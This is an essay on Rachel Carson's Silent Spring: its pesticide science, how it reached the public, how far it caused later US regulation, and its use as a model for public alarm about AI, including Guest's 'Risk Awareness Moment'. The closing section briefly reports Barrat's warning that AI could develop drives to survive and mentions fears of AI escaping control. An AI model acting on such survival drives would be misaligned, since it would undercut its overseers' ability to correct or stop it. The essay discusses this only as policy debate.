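# Rachel Carson's Silent Spring as a model for public alarm about AI

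## What Silent Spring argued and how it reached the public

*Silent Spring* is a 1962 book about pesticides by Rachel Carson, an American marine biologist and best-selling nature writer. It is the standard example of a risk awakening, in which a large public comes to see a technology as dangerous and wants the government to act. Within a year after a magazine began serializing the book, President Kennedy had ordered an inquiry, his science advisers had endorsed much of what Carson wrote, and she had testified before a Senate subcommittee. Historians often credit her with more. Mart (2010), in *Rhetoric and Response*, calls her the "godmother" of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and of the ban on DDT, the best known of the chemicals she attacked. People who want stronger rules for artificial intelligence have asked for their own Silent Spring moment, a risk awakening that starts with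 a book or other public warning and leads to regulation.

### DDT and its regulators

DDT is a cheap, long-lasting synthetic insecticide. A German chemist first made it in 1874, and Paul Müller of Switzerland won a Nobel Prize for discovering in 1939 that it kills insects. Carson tells this history early in *Silent Spring* (1962; reissued by Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2015). During the Second World War the Allies dusted soldiers, refugees and prisoners with DDT to kill lice, and after 1945 farmers began using it and other chlorinated hydrocarbons. Americans used about 350 million pounds of insecticide in 1962, on roughly one acre in 20 of the 48 contiguous states, according to the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Use of Pesticides* (1963). They also bought more than one aerosol "bug bomb" per household each year.

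The government itself did some of the most resented spraying. In 1957, as Mart recounts, the US Department of Agriculture set out to eradicate two insects, the gypsy moth and the imported fire ant. Aircraft sprayed DDT in oil against the moth and spread granules of dieldrin and heptachlor, both more toxic than DDT, against the ant. Fish and birds died in the South afterward, and on Long Island a group of residents led by the ornithologist Robert Cushman Murphy went to court to stop the planes. Carson was soon corresponding with people in that fight, including Marjorie Spock and Mary Richards, who sued the government over DDT on their land, according to EHN's *Silent Springs, Windswept Seas* (2026), an account of a Yale exhibition of her papers.

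The Department of Agriculture also regulated pesticides. Companies had to register a pesticide with the department before shipping it across state lines, and the department checked that the product worked and that, used as the label directed, it posed no undue hazard to people or domestic animals. If the chemical left residues on food, the Food and Drug Administration first had to set a legal limit. The President's Science Advisory Committee found large gaps in this system. Fish and wildlife had no clear protection. Outside the government's own programs, federal law placed almost no controls on how buyers used a product after sale. A company whose product the department had refused could demand registration "under protest", which the department then had to grant, and nothing on the label showed that the product had been refused. A board reviewed federal spraying programs, but its members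 came from the departments that did the spraying, and although it had modified many programs, it had never recommended ending one.

### Carson's case

In *Silent Spring*, Carson combined more than a decade of other people's findings, from medical journals, wildlife reports and the Agriculture Department's own bulletins, into a single argument. She did no experiments for the book.

The argument of Silent Spring starts with the persistence of the new insecticides, many of which break down so slowly that each spraying adds to what the last one left. Silent Spring cites potato fields with up to 15 pounds of DDT per acre and a cranberry bog with 34.5. Chemists had recovered 15 percent of a dose of chlordane, another chlorinated hydrocarbon, twelve years after it was applied. A claim such as "a pound of DDT to the acre is harmless" therefore means little if the farmer sprays every year.

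These chemicals also dissolve in fat, so animals store them faster than they excrete them. A diet with a tenth of a part per million of DDT could leave 10 to 15 parts per million in body fat. An animal that eats many others takes in the chemicals stored in their bodies, so the concentration can rise at each step up the food chain. This is called biomagnification. Carson's best illustration is Clear Lake, a fishing resort about 90 miles north of San Francisco.

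Enormous swarms of non-biting gnats were a nuisance at Clear Lake. In 1949 the authorities treated the water with DDD, a close relative of DDT that seemed less harmful to fish. They surveyed the lake to calculate its volume, then added one part of DDD to 70 million parts of water. The gnats came back, and in 1954 the authorities raised the dose to one part in 50 million, or 0.02 parts per million. That winter more than a hundred western grebes, a fish-eating diving bird, died on the lake. More died after a third treatment in 1957. The carcasses showed no sign of infection, and the cause began to emerge only when someone tested the birds' fat.

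| Where the DDD was | Parts per million | Multiple of the level in the water |
|---|---|---|
| Water, highest dose | 0.02 | 1 |
| Plankton | about 5 | 250 |
| Plant-eating fish | 40 to 300 | 2,000 to 15,000 |
| Brown bullhead, the highest fish reading | 2,500 | 125,000 |
| Grebes, in their fat | 1,600 | 80,000 |

The multiples are calculated from Carson's concentrations. Her text says the plankton held "about 25 times" the water's level, but her own figures give about 250 times. The President's Science Advisory Committee, which retold the case in 1963, described the fish readings as concentrations in fat. Fat holds far more of the chemical than the rest of the animal, so part of the jump from plankton to fish comes from the choice of tissue. The committee also noted that the grebes had somewhat less in their fat than the fish they ate. The overall rise was real and very large, but the concentration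 did not increase at every step of the food chain.

Shortly after the last treatment, nobody could find any DDD in the water, but 23 months later the plankton still held 5.3 parts per million. Testing only the water would have missed this contamination. The nesting grebes had fallen from more than 1,000 pairs to about 30 in 1960, and observers saw no young. California stopped the use of DDD in the lake in 1959, although its public health department saw no hazard to people.

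Carson's argument about resistance would have troubled even readers who didn't care about wildlife. A spray kills the susceptible insects, the few that can survive it breed, and after some generations the whole population can survive it. Scientists knew of about a dozen resistant species before 1945 and 137 by 1960. Among the mosquitoes that carry malaria, the number rose from 5 to 28 in about four years. In Korea in the winter of 1950–51, soldiers treated with DDT powder ended up with more lice than before. The Agriculture Department's 1952 yearbook had advised farmers who met resistance to apply more insecticide or apply it more often, which by Carson's reasoning could only speed up the process. Heavy spraying was therefore making the chemicals less effective for public health, which mattered to Carson because, as she wrote, no responsible person wanted to ignore insect-borne disease.

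Carson also described bird deaths in towns that sprayed their elms with DDT to kill the beetles that spread Dutch elm disease. Earthworms ate the fallen leaves, and robins ate the worms and died. The President's Science Advisory Committee accepted this explanation and reported that nearly 80 percent of birds died in some heavily treated areas.

Carson's evidence on human health was weaker. She cited studies that found 5.3 to 7.4 parts per million of DDT in the bodies of people with no special exposure, and compared this with experiments in which 5 parts per million had damaged animals' livers. The comparison suggested a danger but did not demonstrate one. Volunteers who swallowed up to 35 milligrams of DDT a day showed no apparent ill effects over 18 months, though the science advisers thought such small studies could not settle the long-term question. Carson also sometimes overstated her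 sources. *Reading Rachel Carson*, a critical essay in The New Atlantis, traced her mention of "medical reports" of low sperm counts among crop dusters to one doctor's letter about three men, published in a medical journal. The journal's expert had replied that DDT was not known to have that effect.

Carson's last argument is political, and it holds even if much of the toxicology is in doubt. Officials and companies had exposed millions of people to these chemicals "without their consent and often without their knowledge". Carson held that citizens who bear a risk have a right to know the facts and to decide whether to keep bearing it.

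Carson's demands were moderate. She wrote that she did not contend "that chemical insecticides must never be used". She wanted smaller doses and better timing, and pointed to apple growers in Nova Scotia who got equally good crops while spending 10 to 20 percent of what most other apple regions spent on insecticide. Her last chapter, on biological alternatives, describes the campaign against the screw-worm, a fly whose larvae eat into living cattle. Government scientists bred the flies, sterilized them with radiation and released about 3.5 billion over the Southeast in 17 months. Wild females mated with sterile males and laid eggs that never hatched, and by early 1959 the fly had vanished from the region. Carson's admirers in the press repeatedly stressed that she did not want a total ban, and Mart quotes one newspaper in which Carson said she was tired of explaining this "for the zillionth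 time".

### From the magazine to the Senate

In January 1962 Carson sent *The New Yorker* fifteen of her seventeen chapters. The magazine ran a condensed version in three consecutive issues from 16 June, prompting what she called "a tidal wave of letters", according to the Library of America (2018). By mid-August she had received more than 400 herself, and three members of the House and one senator had read passages into the Congressional Record. On 22 July the *New York Times* ran the headline "'Silent Spring' is Now Noisy Summer". On 29 August a reporter asked President Kennedy whether the government would look more closely at pesticides, and he replied that it already was, "particularly, of course, since Miss Carson's book". The book had not yet come out, but the serial had led him to ask his science advisers to investigate, the historian Mark Stoll writes in *Rachel Carson's Silent Spring,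 a Book that Changed the World* (2012).

Houghton Mifflin published *Silent Spring* on 27 September 1962 and printed 100,000 copies. The Book-of-the-Month Club made it the October selection. By the time Carson died of cancer in April 1964, the book had sold more than a million copies.

The chemical industry began its campaign before publication. Velsicol, which made chlordane, threatened the publisher, Houghton Mifflin, with a libel suit and warned *Audubon* magazine against printing excerpts. Another company threatened *The New Yorker*, whose editor told it to go ahead and sue, but nobody did. According to Encyclopedia.com's introduction to John M. Lee's *'Silent Spring' is Now Noisy Summer* (1962), a *Times* story, Carson had expected such threats and had asked Houghton Mifflin to have lawyers check the manuscript line by line. According to the same introduction, the industry's trade association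 spent more than $250,000 against the book. Stoll puts the association's public relations fund at $25,000, and the tenfold difference gives reason to doubt both figures.

Monsanto wrote a parody, "The Desolate Year", in which insects and disease overrun an America without pesticides, and mailed 5,000 copies to editors and reviewers. Distillations, a history of science magazine, dates the parody to the month after *Silent Spring* appeared. Robert White-Stevens of the chemical company American Cyanamid used the Audubon Society's Christmas bird counts to claim that robins had increased by nearly 1,200 percent in two decades. The Environment & Society Portal's *Industrial and Agricultural Interests Fight Back* reports that farm newsletters spread the claim and that scientists quickly refuted it once it reached a journal in 1964. Other critics attacked Carson herself as hysterical, sentimental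 or an ally of food faddists. In a speech after publication, Carson said that some critics accepted her facts but assured the public that the incidents lay in the past and that industry and government had already dealt with them.

One fair complaint was that Carson said little about how pesticides had helped increase harvests and control disease. A reviewer in *Science* likened the book to a prosecutor's plea. Her defenders answered that the industry had already advertised the benefits enough. The dispute probably helped the book's sales.

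Television brought the argument to people who had not read the book. On 3 April 1963 CBS aired an hour-long program, "The Silent Spring of Rachel Carson". Between 10 and 15 million people watched, according to *"The Silent Spring of Rachel Carson" Broadcast* on National History Day, a student history site, so the figure is rough. White-Stevens, wearing a lab coat, said that if people followed Carson "we would return to the Dark Ages". Carson, who was having radiation treatment and wearing a wig, sat on a porch or in a study and spoke quietly about what nobody yet knew, such as the effect of pesticides on children exposed from birth. Federal officials also appeared. *The CBS Report That Helped 'Silent Spring' Be Heard* (Weeks, 2007) quotes the head of the Rachel Carson Council, who thought the officials knew less about the subject than they should have. The day after the broadcast, Senator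 Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut announced hearings.

Kennedy released his advisers' report on 15 May. Carson and most of the press saw it as a vindication, and they were largely right. The panel found that the government relied on poorer evidence when judging whether a pesticide was safe than when judging whether it worked. They wanted to end registration under protest, and wrote that eliminating persistent toxic pesticides "should be the goal". They also credited Carson by name, saying that people had been "generally unaware" of the toxicity of pesticides until her book. But they thought that pesticide use had to continue and devoted a chapter to its benefits. They were also less worried than Carson about food, in which they found residues to be low and rarely above the legal limits. Their endorsement carried weight partly because it was qualified. The members were also hard to dismiss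 as conservationists, since they included the Nobel laureate James Watson and the director of Connecticut's agricultural research station.

The hearings opened the next day. When Carson testified on 4 June, Ribicoff greeted her with "You are the lady who started all this", echoing what Lincoln supposedly said to Harriet Beecher Stowe about *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and the Civil War. Carson asked for a commission to decide pesticide questions in the broad public interest, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *From Silent Spring To Noisy Summer*.

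### Why people listened

Carson's readers were already used to fearing invisible poisons. Open-air nuclear tests had spread radioactive fallout around the world, and scientists in St. Louis were finding one of its products, strontium 90, in baby teeth. Strontium 90 is the first pollutant Carson names. Comparing pesticides to fallout helped her explain them, because her audience already understood that something nobody could see or taste might fall from the sky, enter the food and lodge in the body. Shortly before Thanksgiving 1959, the government announced that some of the cranberry crop carried traces of a weedkiller that caused thyroid cancer in rats, and shoppers all but stopped buying cranberries. In the summer of 1962, between the serial and the book, Americans learned that thalidomide, a drug that doctors abroad had prescribed for morning sickness, had caused severe birth defects. Frances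 Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept it off the US market.

These events created an audience for a warning about chemicals, but they did not determine whose warning people would listen to. Earlier in 1962 Murray Bookchin, a radical writer in New York, had published *Our Synthetic Environment* under the pen name Lewis Herber. He too warned about pesticides, as part of a wider attack on food additives, radiation and life in big cities, but few people noticed. Articles critical of DDT had also been ignored when they appeared in *Harper's*, *The Atlantic Monthly*, *Time* and *The New Yorker* itself as early as 1945.

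Bookchin's readers had lived through the same fallout and cranberry scare, so those cannot explain why Carson's book succeeded and his did not. Thalidomide might explain a little, since that news broke too late to help him, but Carson's serial had already begun to draw letters by then. Stoll lists Carson's fame first among the reasons, and this seems right. Her earlier book *The Sea Around Us* had spent 86 weeks on the best-seller list, while Bookchin was publishing under a name most readers didn't know. She also wrote far better than most people who knew the chemistry, and her target was narrower. Somebody alarmed by *Silent Spring* could write to a senator about a particular group of products and the department that licensed them, whereas Bookchin's remedy was to reorganize modern society. The narrow target also gave a particular industry reason to fight back, which brought the book more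 news coverage.

Two books are too few to show which of these advantages mattered most, and several came together, since Carson's fame helped get her work into the magazine and the book club. Her agent sent advance proofs to scientists and prominent people so that she would have respectable defenders before the attacks came. When the Book-of-the-Month Club chose *Silent Spring*, Carson wrote to her friend Dorothy Freeman with "deep satisfaction" that it would reach "farms and hamlets all over the country", places where people had never seen a bookstore, let alone *The New Yorker*.

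## How much of the later regulation the book caused

Most of the laws and orders that people now credit to *Silent Spring* came long after the 1963 inquiry and hearings, and a lot else had happened by then.

| Change | Date | Time after publication |
|---|---|---|
| Congress ends registration "under protest" | May 1964 | 1 year 7 months |
| The EPA opens | 2 December 1970 | 8 years 2 months |
| The EPA cancels the remaining crop uses of DDT | 14 June 1972 | 9 years 8 months |
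| Congress rewrites the pesticide law | 21 October 1972 | 10 years |
| An appeals court upholds the DDT order | 13 December 1973 | 11 years 2 months |
| Toxic Substances Control Act | October 1976 | 14 years |

The book influenced the 1964 amendment more than any other later regulation. Kennedy's science advisers had recommended the amendment in the report that the book prompted, and Congress passed it a month after Carson died. The change was small. Companies could no longer insist on selling a product that the Department of Agriculture had refused, but the department remained in charge and DDT was still on sale.

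### How the United States gave up DDT

The government began using less DDT before *Silent Spring* came out. According to the EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975), the Forest Service stopped spraying DDT on protective strips around water in 1957, and a year later the Department of Agriculture began to phase DDT out of its own programs. The department sprayed 4.9 million acres in 1957 and just over 100,000 in 1967. Total US use peaked at about 80 million pounds in 1959, three years before the book, and had fallen by about 85 percent, to just under 12 million pounds, by the early 1970s, before the national ban took effect.

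The EPA gives four reasons for the fall in DDT use: insects became resistant, better alternatives appeared, the public grew worried, and governments restricted it. Resistance and new products would have cut sales even without *Silent Spring*. The book could have contributed through public worry and the restrictions that followed from it, but the EPA doesn't say how much each cause contributed.

The market was not going to end DDT use, though. In 1968 DDT still made up a quarter, by weight, of the insecticide used on 21 major crops, according to *Pesticide Use in U.S. Agriculture*, a Department of Agriculture study (Fernandez-Cornejo, Nehring and colleagues, 2014). Between 1963 and 1969 four government committees recommended phasing DDT out, but the department responded by canceling only a few uses at a time, starting in late 1967 with uses such as those on house flies, roaches and cabbage.

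A small group of scientists and activists on Long Island forced a decision. According to The Washington Post (2023), they had sued the Suffolk County mosquito control commission over DDT, and a commission official had eaten some in public to show that it was safe. The court threw the suit out, but the county stopped using DDT anyway. "We won while losing", one of the group says in a tribute published by the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), which ten of them founded in 1967. In a prospectus from about 1970, quoted by Stony Brook University, EDF wrote that scientific testimony in court "exerts far greater influence on public policy" than the same knowledge in a journal or an advisory panel. The fate of the four committees' advice is some evidence for that claim.

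Carson's book influenced later court cases, but the earlier Long Island lawsuits over gypsy moth spraying had also influenced the book.

EDF also had evidence that Carson had lacked. She had reported that eagles were failing to raise young, but she did not know why. In 1967 the British ornithologist Derek Ratcliffe compared old and new eggs and found that the shells of peregrines and sparrowhawks had become thinner since the late 1940s, when DDT came into wide use. Other researchers traced the thinning to DDE, which forms when DDT breaks down in the environment. Thin-shelled eggs broke in the nest. *DDT*, a 2013 European Environment Agency chapter by Bouwman, Bornman and colleagues, suggests that DDT came under scrutiny early partly because so many people watch birds. PCBs, industrial chemicals that did their worst damage to seals, escaped notice for longer because the only people who regularly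 saw seals were fishermen who considered them pests.

EDF took its case to Wisconsin, where scientists warned state regulators about DDT, and Wisconsin became one of eight states to outlaw it except in emergencies. EDF also sued the federal government, and in January 1971 a court ordered the EPA, then a month old, to start canceling every remaining DDT registration. William Ruckelshaus, the agency's first administrator, twice refused to suspend sales in the meantime because he saw no imminent hazard, so DDT stayed on the market through a seven-month hearing with 125 expert witnesses and 9,312 pages of transcript.

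The hearing examiner recommended keeping the remaining uses of DDT, but Ruckelshaus overruled him, citing its persistence, spread through the environment, biomagnification, toxic effects and the availability of less harmful substitutes. The industry sued to overturn his order and EDF sued to extend it, but the court left it standing. The Environmental Law Reporter (1974) reported one assessment that this was the first time a citizens' group had permanently stopped an environmentally damaging activity nationwide and had an appeals court affirm the result.

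Ruckelshaus's order vindicated Carson's reasoning because it relied on persistence and biomagnification, the core of her case. But he took both points from the record of a hearing that EDF's lawsuit had prompted. The book probably contributed by leading the public to associate DDT with danger before then.

### Where the EPA came from

*The Birth of EPA* (Lewis, 1985), published in the EPA's own magazine, makes the boldest claim for the book. It calls the agency "the extended shadow of Rachel Carson" and compares *Silent Spring* to *Uncle Tom's Cabin*. Yet it opens by naming decades of "rampant and highly visible pollution" as the most pivotal factor in the agency's creation.

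The agency's makeup fits the pollution explanation better. Nixon assembled it from existing programs (15 from five agencies, according to an EPA retrospective). The federal air and water pollution programs formed its core. The water program dated from 1948 and the air program from 1955, after smog had blanketed Los Angeles and trapped polluted air had killed people in Donora, Pennsylvania. Pesticides were a smaller part of the agency's work.

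Silent Spring came out in 1962, so more recent events better explain why the Environmental Protection Agency was created in 1970. In early 1969 an offshore well near Santa Barbara, California, fouled beaches with oil, and in June the polluted Cuyahoga River caught fire in Cleveland. Neither disaster involved pesticides. Nixon set up an environmental council in May 1969. Critics called it ceremonial, and in December he appointed a committee to consider a separate agency. On New Year's Day 1970 he signed the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects. A commission under the businessman Roy Ash recommended an independent agency on 15 April. A week later 20 million people took part in the first Earth Day, which added to the pressure on Nixon, who admitted that he had at first been reluctant. He sent his reorganization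 plan to Congress on 9 July.

Carson's ideas were nonetheless part of the public mood when this regulation came about. Lewis thinks concern about air and water spread from her readers to the wider public, and that news of the defoliants American forces used in Vietnam made people more receptive to her ideas. That is plausible, but he offers no polling or other evidence for it.

The link is firmer for one part of the plan, which took pesticide registration away from the Department of Agriculture. Nixon argued that a department's main mission would bias its environmental decisions. Carson had complained of much the same thing, and in 1963 she had asked the Senate for an independent body to decide pesticide questions. Williams (1993), in *The Guardian*, a history of the EPA's early years, adds that Agriculture's pesticide program had often worked to thwart the health department's. Abraham Ribicoff,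 the senator who had questioned Carson, led the panel that approved Nixon's plan in September 1970. Within a week of the EPA's opening, Ruckelshaus told an audience that the agency had "no obligation to promote commerce or agriculture". None of this proves that the White House had Carson in mind, but Congress had known of the idea since her testimony.

### The laws of 1972 and 1976

The pesticide law of October 1972 is close to what Carson wanted. It let the EPA regulate how buyers used pesticides, filling a gap the 1963 advisers had found, and review products already on sale. The EPA later canceled registrations of aldrin, dieldrin, chlordane and heptachlor, all of which Carson had attacked. The law also allowed emergency exemptions. In 1974 the EPA let the Forest Service spray DDT against a moth epidemic in northwestern forests, and in 1975 it refused Louisiana's request to use 2.25 million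 pounds of it on cotton.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covers industrial chemicals but not pesticides, so any connection with *Silent Spring* is indirect. One connection runs through Sweden, where Stockholm University set up a government-funded laboratory in 1964, less than a year after the book appeared in Swedish, to look for DDT in the environment. By 1966 that work had identified PCBs as environmental contaminants, a discovery that Bouwman and colleagues find hard to imagine without the book. Ten years later, PCBs were the only group of chemicals that Congress singled out for a ban in the Act. The book had a real influence on the Act, but many other people and decisions came in between.

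### The case that Carson gets too much credit

In *The Myth of Silent Spring* (2018), the historian Chad Montrie rejects the story that one book launched the environmental movement among educated white suburbanites. He traces the movement to the nineteenth century, when people in industrial towns began to resist the damage that manufacturing did to their surroundings. Labor unions, sportsmen's clubs, racial and ethnic organizations and community groups later joined this resistance. One of his cases is the Appalachian campaign against strip-mining, which came close to winning a federal ban in the early 1970s.

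Montrie accepts Carson's science, but in *Prof. Chad Montrie Challenges "The Myth of Silent Spring" in New Book* (Webster, 2018) he says she paid little attention to Mexican and Mexican-American farmworkers. He thinks her call for change led growers to switch to pesticides that broke down faster and so were safer for consumers, but were more toxic to the people in the fields. The United Farm Workers won limits on pesticides through union contracts and a boycott of table grapes, with little help from the main environmental organizations.

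This claim has some support. When the EPA canceled DDT, it delayed the order by six months and joined the Department of Agriculture in a program to teach people how to handle the highly toxic organophosphates that would replace it. But Carson had warned about organophosphates too. Montrie's most striking figure is that 71 percent of migrant farmworkers had symptoms of chemical poisoning by the mid-1960s, but almost all of the federal restrictions on DDT came later and so cannot have caused those symptoms.

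Montrie is persuasive about the origins of the movement, but that doesn't explain what changed pesticide law, and the older protests he describes had not produced anything like Kennedy's inquiry. The EPA would probably still have opened within a few years of 1970 without *Silent Spring*, because smog and filthy rivers were reason enough. DDT use would have kept falling, though cotton growers might have continued some use for longer. The 1963 inquiry and the 1964 amendment are much harder to imagine without the book, and the Department of Agriculture's loss of control over pesticides is somewhat harder to imagine.

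### Pesticide use after the book

Carson wanted farmers to use far less pesticide, but for decades after the book they used more. Fernandez-Cornejo and colleagues report the weight of active ingredients applied to 21 crops, which account for roughly 72 percent of conventional pesticide use in US agriculture.

| Million pounds | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pesticides | 196 | 350 | 630 | 516 |
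| Herbicides | 35 | 169 | 468 | 394 |
| Insecticides | 114 | 124 | 105 | 29 |

Total pesticide use peaked in 1981 at 632 million pounds, more than three times the 1960 figure. The growth came from herbicides, which had become cheap compared with the labor and fuel needed to remove weeds by machine. Between 1952 and 1976, the share of corn acreage treated with them rose from 10 to 90 percent. Carson had also objected to indiscriminate use of herbicides, but most of her book is about insecticides, whose use peaked at 158 million pounds in 1972, the year of the DDT order.

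Regulation partly explains the later fall in insecticide use, since the bans on DDT and its relatives forced growers and manufacturers to find replacements. From 1996 farmers could also buy corn and cotton genetically engineered to make their own insecticide. Measuring use by weight exaggerates the improvement, because newer products work at much lower doses. In malaria control, for instance, the recommended dose of DDT is on average 60 times that of pyrethroids, a newer class of insecticide. Regulation after *Silent Spring* changed which chemicals farmers used much more than it reduced how much they sprayed.

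### How Carson's science has held up

Carson was right that pesticides were harming birds. The eggshell studies explained how, and the recoveries after the bans were strong further evidence. White-tailed eagles on the Baltic began to breed successfully again after Sweden restricted DDT. The United States declared the bald eagle endangered in 1967 and took it off the list of threatened species in 2007.

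The evidence on human cancer is much weaker. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classified DDT as "probably carcinogenic to humans" (IARC 2015). It found sufficient evidence in animals but only limited evidence in people, with links to non-Hodgkin lymphoma and to testicular and liver cancer. The classification rates the strength of the evidence that a substance can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes at ordinary exposures. Studies of workers exposed to DDT showed no increase in cancer, according to the Washington State Department of Health's *What is DDT?*.

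IARC found no overall association between breast cancer and the DDT in women's blood or fat, but age at exposure may matter. Bouwman and colleagues describe a large effect in a single 2007 study, which used blood samples taken from pregnant women between 1959 and 1967. Among women who had been 14 or younger when DDT came into use in 1945, those with the highest DDT levels were five times as likely to develop breast cancer as those with the lowest. The study found no link among women exposed only later in life.

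Carson's claim about low sperm counts among crop dusters was poorly sourced, but later research gives it some support. A study of young men in a South African malaria area, who had very high levels of DDT in their bodies, found impaired semen quality, though such studies cannot rule out other causes.

Lewis thinks that hidden poisons in their own food alarmed Carson's readers more than the prospect of a spring without birds. If so, the public responded most strongly to the part of her case with the least support. The law relied more on the better-supported part. In 1975 the EPA noted that DDT's opponents admitted there might be little evidence of direct harm to people and emphasized the damage to wildlife and the food chain instead.

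### Did Carson cause deaths from malaria?

Some defenders of DDT have accused environmentalists of genocide, according to a Society of Environmental Journalists review of a memoir by Charles Wurster, a founder of the Environmental Defense Fund. They argue that Carson's book led to bans on DDT, and that millions of people died because the bans deprived poor countries of a cheap and effective way to control mosquitoes.

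The World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate malaria relied on spraying DDT inside houses. It ended in 1969, three years before the American order against DDT, so the order could not have caused its end. The campaign ended partly because mosquitoes had become resistant, a problem that scientists had reported as early as 1951 and that Carson had stressed. The 1972 order did not apply to public health uses or to exports, which accounted for 67 percent of US production in 1969. Many countries banned DDT on farms during the 1970s, but others went on using it against malaria.

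The critics' best evidence comes from South Africa, which stopped using DDT against malaria in 1996 and switched to pyrethroids. A species of mosquito that resisted pyrethroids, but not DDT, then reinvaded the country and caused serious outbreaks. The government brought DDT back in 2000 and cases fell. Giving up DDT for malaria control can clearly lead to deaths where the alternatives fail. But this was one government's decision, made 34 years after the book, and Carson had not asked for anything like it. Bouwman and colleagues describe the situation as unique to South Africa.

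The outbreaks coincided with negotiations over the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, when some people were proposing a worldwide ban on DDT. The treaty came into force in 2004 with an exception that lets a country use DDT against disease-carrying insects if it follows World Health Organization guidelines and has no safe, effective and affordable local alternative. Countries were still using more than 5,000 tonnes a year around 2010, 82 percent of it in India. The World Health Organization reaffirmed in 2011 that DDT was needed, but it also found that exposure in some sprayed homes was high enough to cause concern, especially for women of childbearing age. The EPA's *DDT* page, last updated in September 2025, still lists DDT among 12 pesticides that the World Health Organization recommends for indoor spraying. The treaty's stated goal is to eliminate DDT eventually,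 but it sets no date.

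## Who has called for an AI equivalent, and what has raised alarm so far

In 2026 the journalist Garrison Lovely published *Obsolete*, a book about the companies trying to replace human labor with AI. Before it came out, he wrote that his "wildest dream" was for it to do for AI "what Silent Spring did for environmentalism", or what Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a 1965 book about dangerous cars, did for consumer safety. Few people have made the comparison so directly, and most of the others who have linked Carson to AI or the technology industry were praising someone else's book.

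### The explicit comparisons

In *Sam Altman Would Hate It*, his announcement of the book, Lovely describes an "Obsoleting Project" in which a small group of people with enormous resources is building machines that produce labor, so that owners of capital will no longer need workers. OpenAI defines its goal as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Lovely thinks that controlling such machines is only part of the problem, because the people who control them could still want the wrong things. He also argues that unregulated companies will do only as much safety work as helps them compete, and that fear of foreign rivals will drive governments to race. Since a technical fix would leave these problems in place, he wants to stop building the machines.

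Lovely first looked for milder proposals that wouldn't make him seem naive, such as a "pause button", but then decided that he wasn't being serious. Carson's more moderate demands were easier to accept in part than a demand to stop. Kennedy's advisers could endorse much of her case and still want farmers to use pesticides.

*Silent Spring* is Lovely's model for what a book can do, but his confidence that stopping is possible comes partly from growing public concern about AI and partly from the Nuclear Freeze movement. That was an early-1980s campaign for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop adding to their nuclear arsenals. Lovely credits this mass movement with making President Reagan reverse himself on arms control.

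*Obsolete*'s independent publisher offered it to early buyers in May, before a wide release on 23 June. Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, called it the best book on AI he had read. The other early reviewers were people Lovely knew, whom he jokingly called an "unbiased panel". In September, Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* took the book seriously as an alternative to both utopian and apocalyptic talk, and noted that it examines obsolescence as political economy rather than from workers' point of view. Lovely had said the open question was whether the book would attract enough attention. He was relying on preorders and word of mouth, while Carson had reached readers through *The New Yorker* and the Book-of-the-Month Club.

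*The Insidious Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, an undated essay by the Canadian ecologist and novelist Nina Munteanu, draws a different lesson from *Silent Spring*. Munteanu, a former environmental consultant, says that industry concentrates on avoiding false alarms (Type 1 errors in statistics), which cost investors money, and often ignores missed dangers (Type 2 errors). She reads Carson as asking instead that the makers of any technology that could plausibly do serious harm have to show that it is safe. She wants the same caution for AI, which she fears people are building to surpass them without asking why. She sees the chemical industry's reply to Carson repeated in Vice President Vance's statement at a Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety.

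Munteanu is right that the burden of proof was central to the pesticide dispute, but her history is less reliable. She includes thinning eggshells in Carson's warning, though Derek Ratcliffe discovered the thinning five years after the book, and she gives Carson most of the credit for the DDT ban. She also concedes that farmers went on using similar pesticides heavily. Carson could point to dead grebes, while Munteanu acknowledges that warnings about AI have been "largely abstract and theoretical".

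The comparison goes back at least to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), which warned that AI could overtake human intelligence and develop drives to survive much like our own. The publisher prints an endorsement by Michael Vassar that calls the book "A Silent Spring for the twenty-first century." Vassar was already concerned about this danger, having been president of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on it. In 2015 *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, reported that his supporters, whom it did not name, compared his book *Superintelligence* to Carson's.

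Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) also attracted the comparison. It is about companies that collect personal data for profit, so the danger it describes is surveillance rather than AI that escapes control. The law professor Chris Hoofnagle called it "the information industry's Silent Spring", a line that Zuboff reprints in *Praise for The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. The Intercept's review, *A Fundamentally Illegitimate Choice* (2019), says that both authors exposed business interests that had "poisoned our world" and expresses the hope that readers will use Zuboff's ideas to fight back. People who compare a book to *Silent Spring* on its jacket mostly mean that it is alarming and important, and neither of these admirers named a law or agency that they wanted Zuboff's book to produce.

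### Risk Awareness Moments

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, proposed the term "Risk Awareness Moment" for a point after which concern about extreme AI risk is high enough to make extreme measures possible, "though not inevitable". He counts a risk as extreme if it is at least on the scale of a global catastrophe, and a measure as extreme if it is politically unthinkable today or very burdensome, such as monitoring exactly what the largest computing clusters are doing. Whose concern matters depends on the measure. AI companies might reach a safety agreement even if only their leaders were alarmed, but a national law needs alarmed officials and perhaps alarmed voters.

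Several older terms describe the event that causes the alarm. AI Impacts, a research group, defines a "trigger event" as a shocking, highly publicized incident that vividly reveals a social problem, and a "fire alarm" as something that creates common knowledge that it is time to act and that acting is socially acceptable. A warning shot is also an event, and people can ignore it. Guest's term refers to the political situation afterward. Concern might jump after one incident, climb in steps or grow so gradually that nobody can say which event mattered. The cause might be something an AI system does, a politician's speech, a film or a book. Guest lists new books about AI risk among the possible causes because his definition doesn't depend on how people became concerned.

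Guest gives three reasons why governments and companies might still fail to act. They may not put adequate measures in place in time. They may understand the danger and decide the benefits are worth the risk. Or they may fail to reach an agreement. For example, the United States and China might each accept limits on training AI but not trust the other to keep them. Time could be short, since AI capable enough to frighten everyone may be nearly capable of causing a catastrophe. If progress is very fast, the public may have no chance to change its mind. Guest also doubts that causing alarm early is always wise, because it could add to the hype and attract reckless developers.

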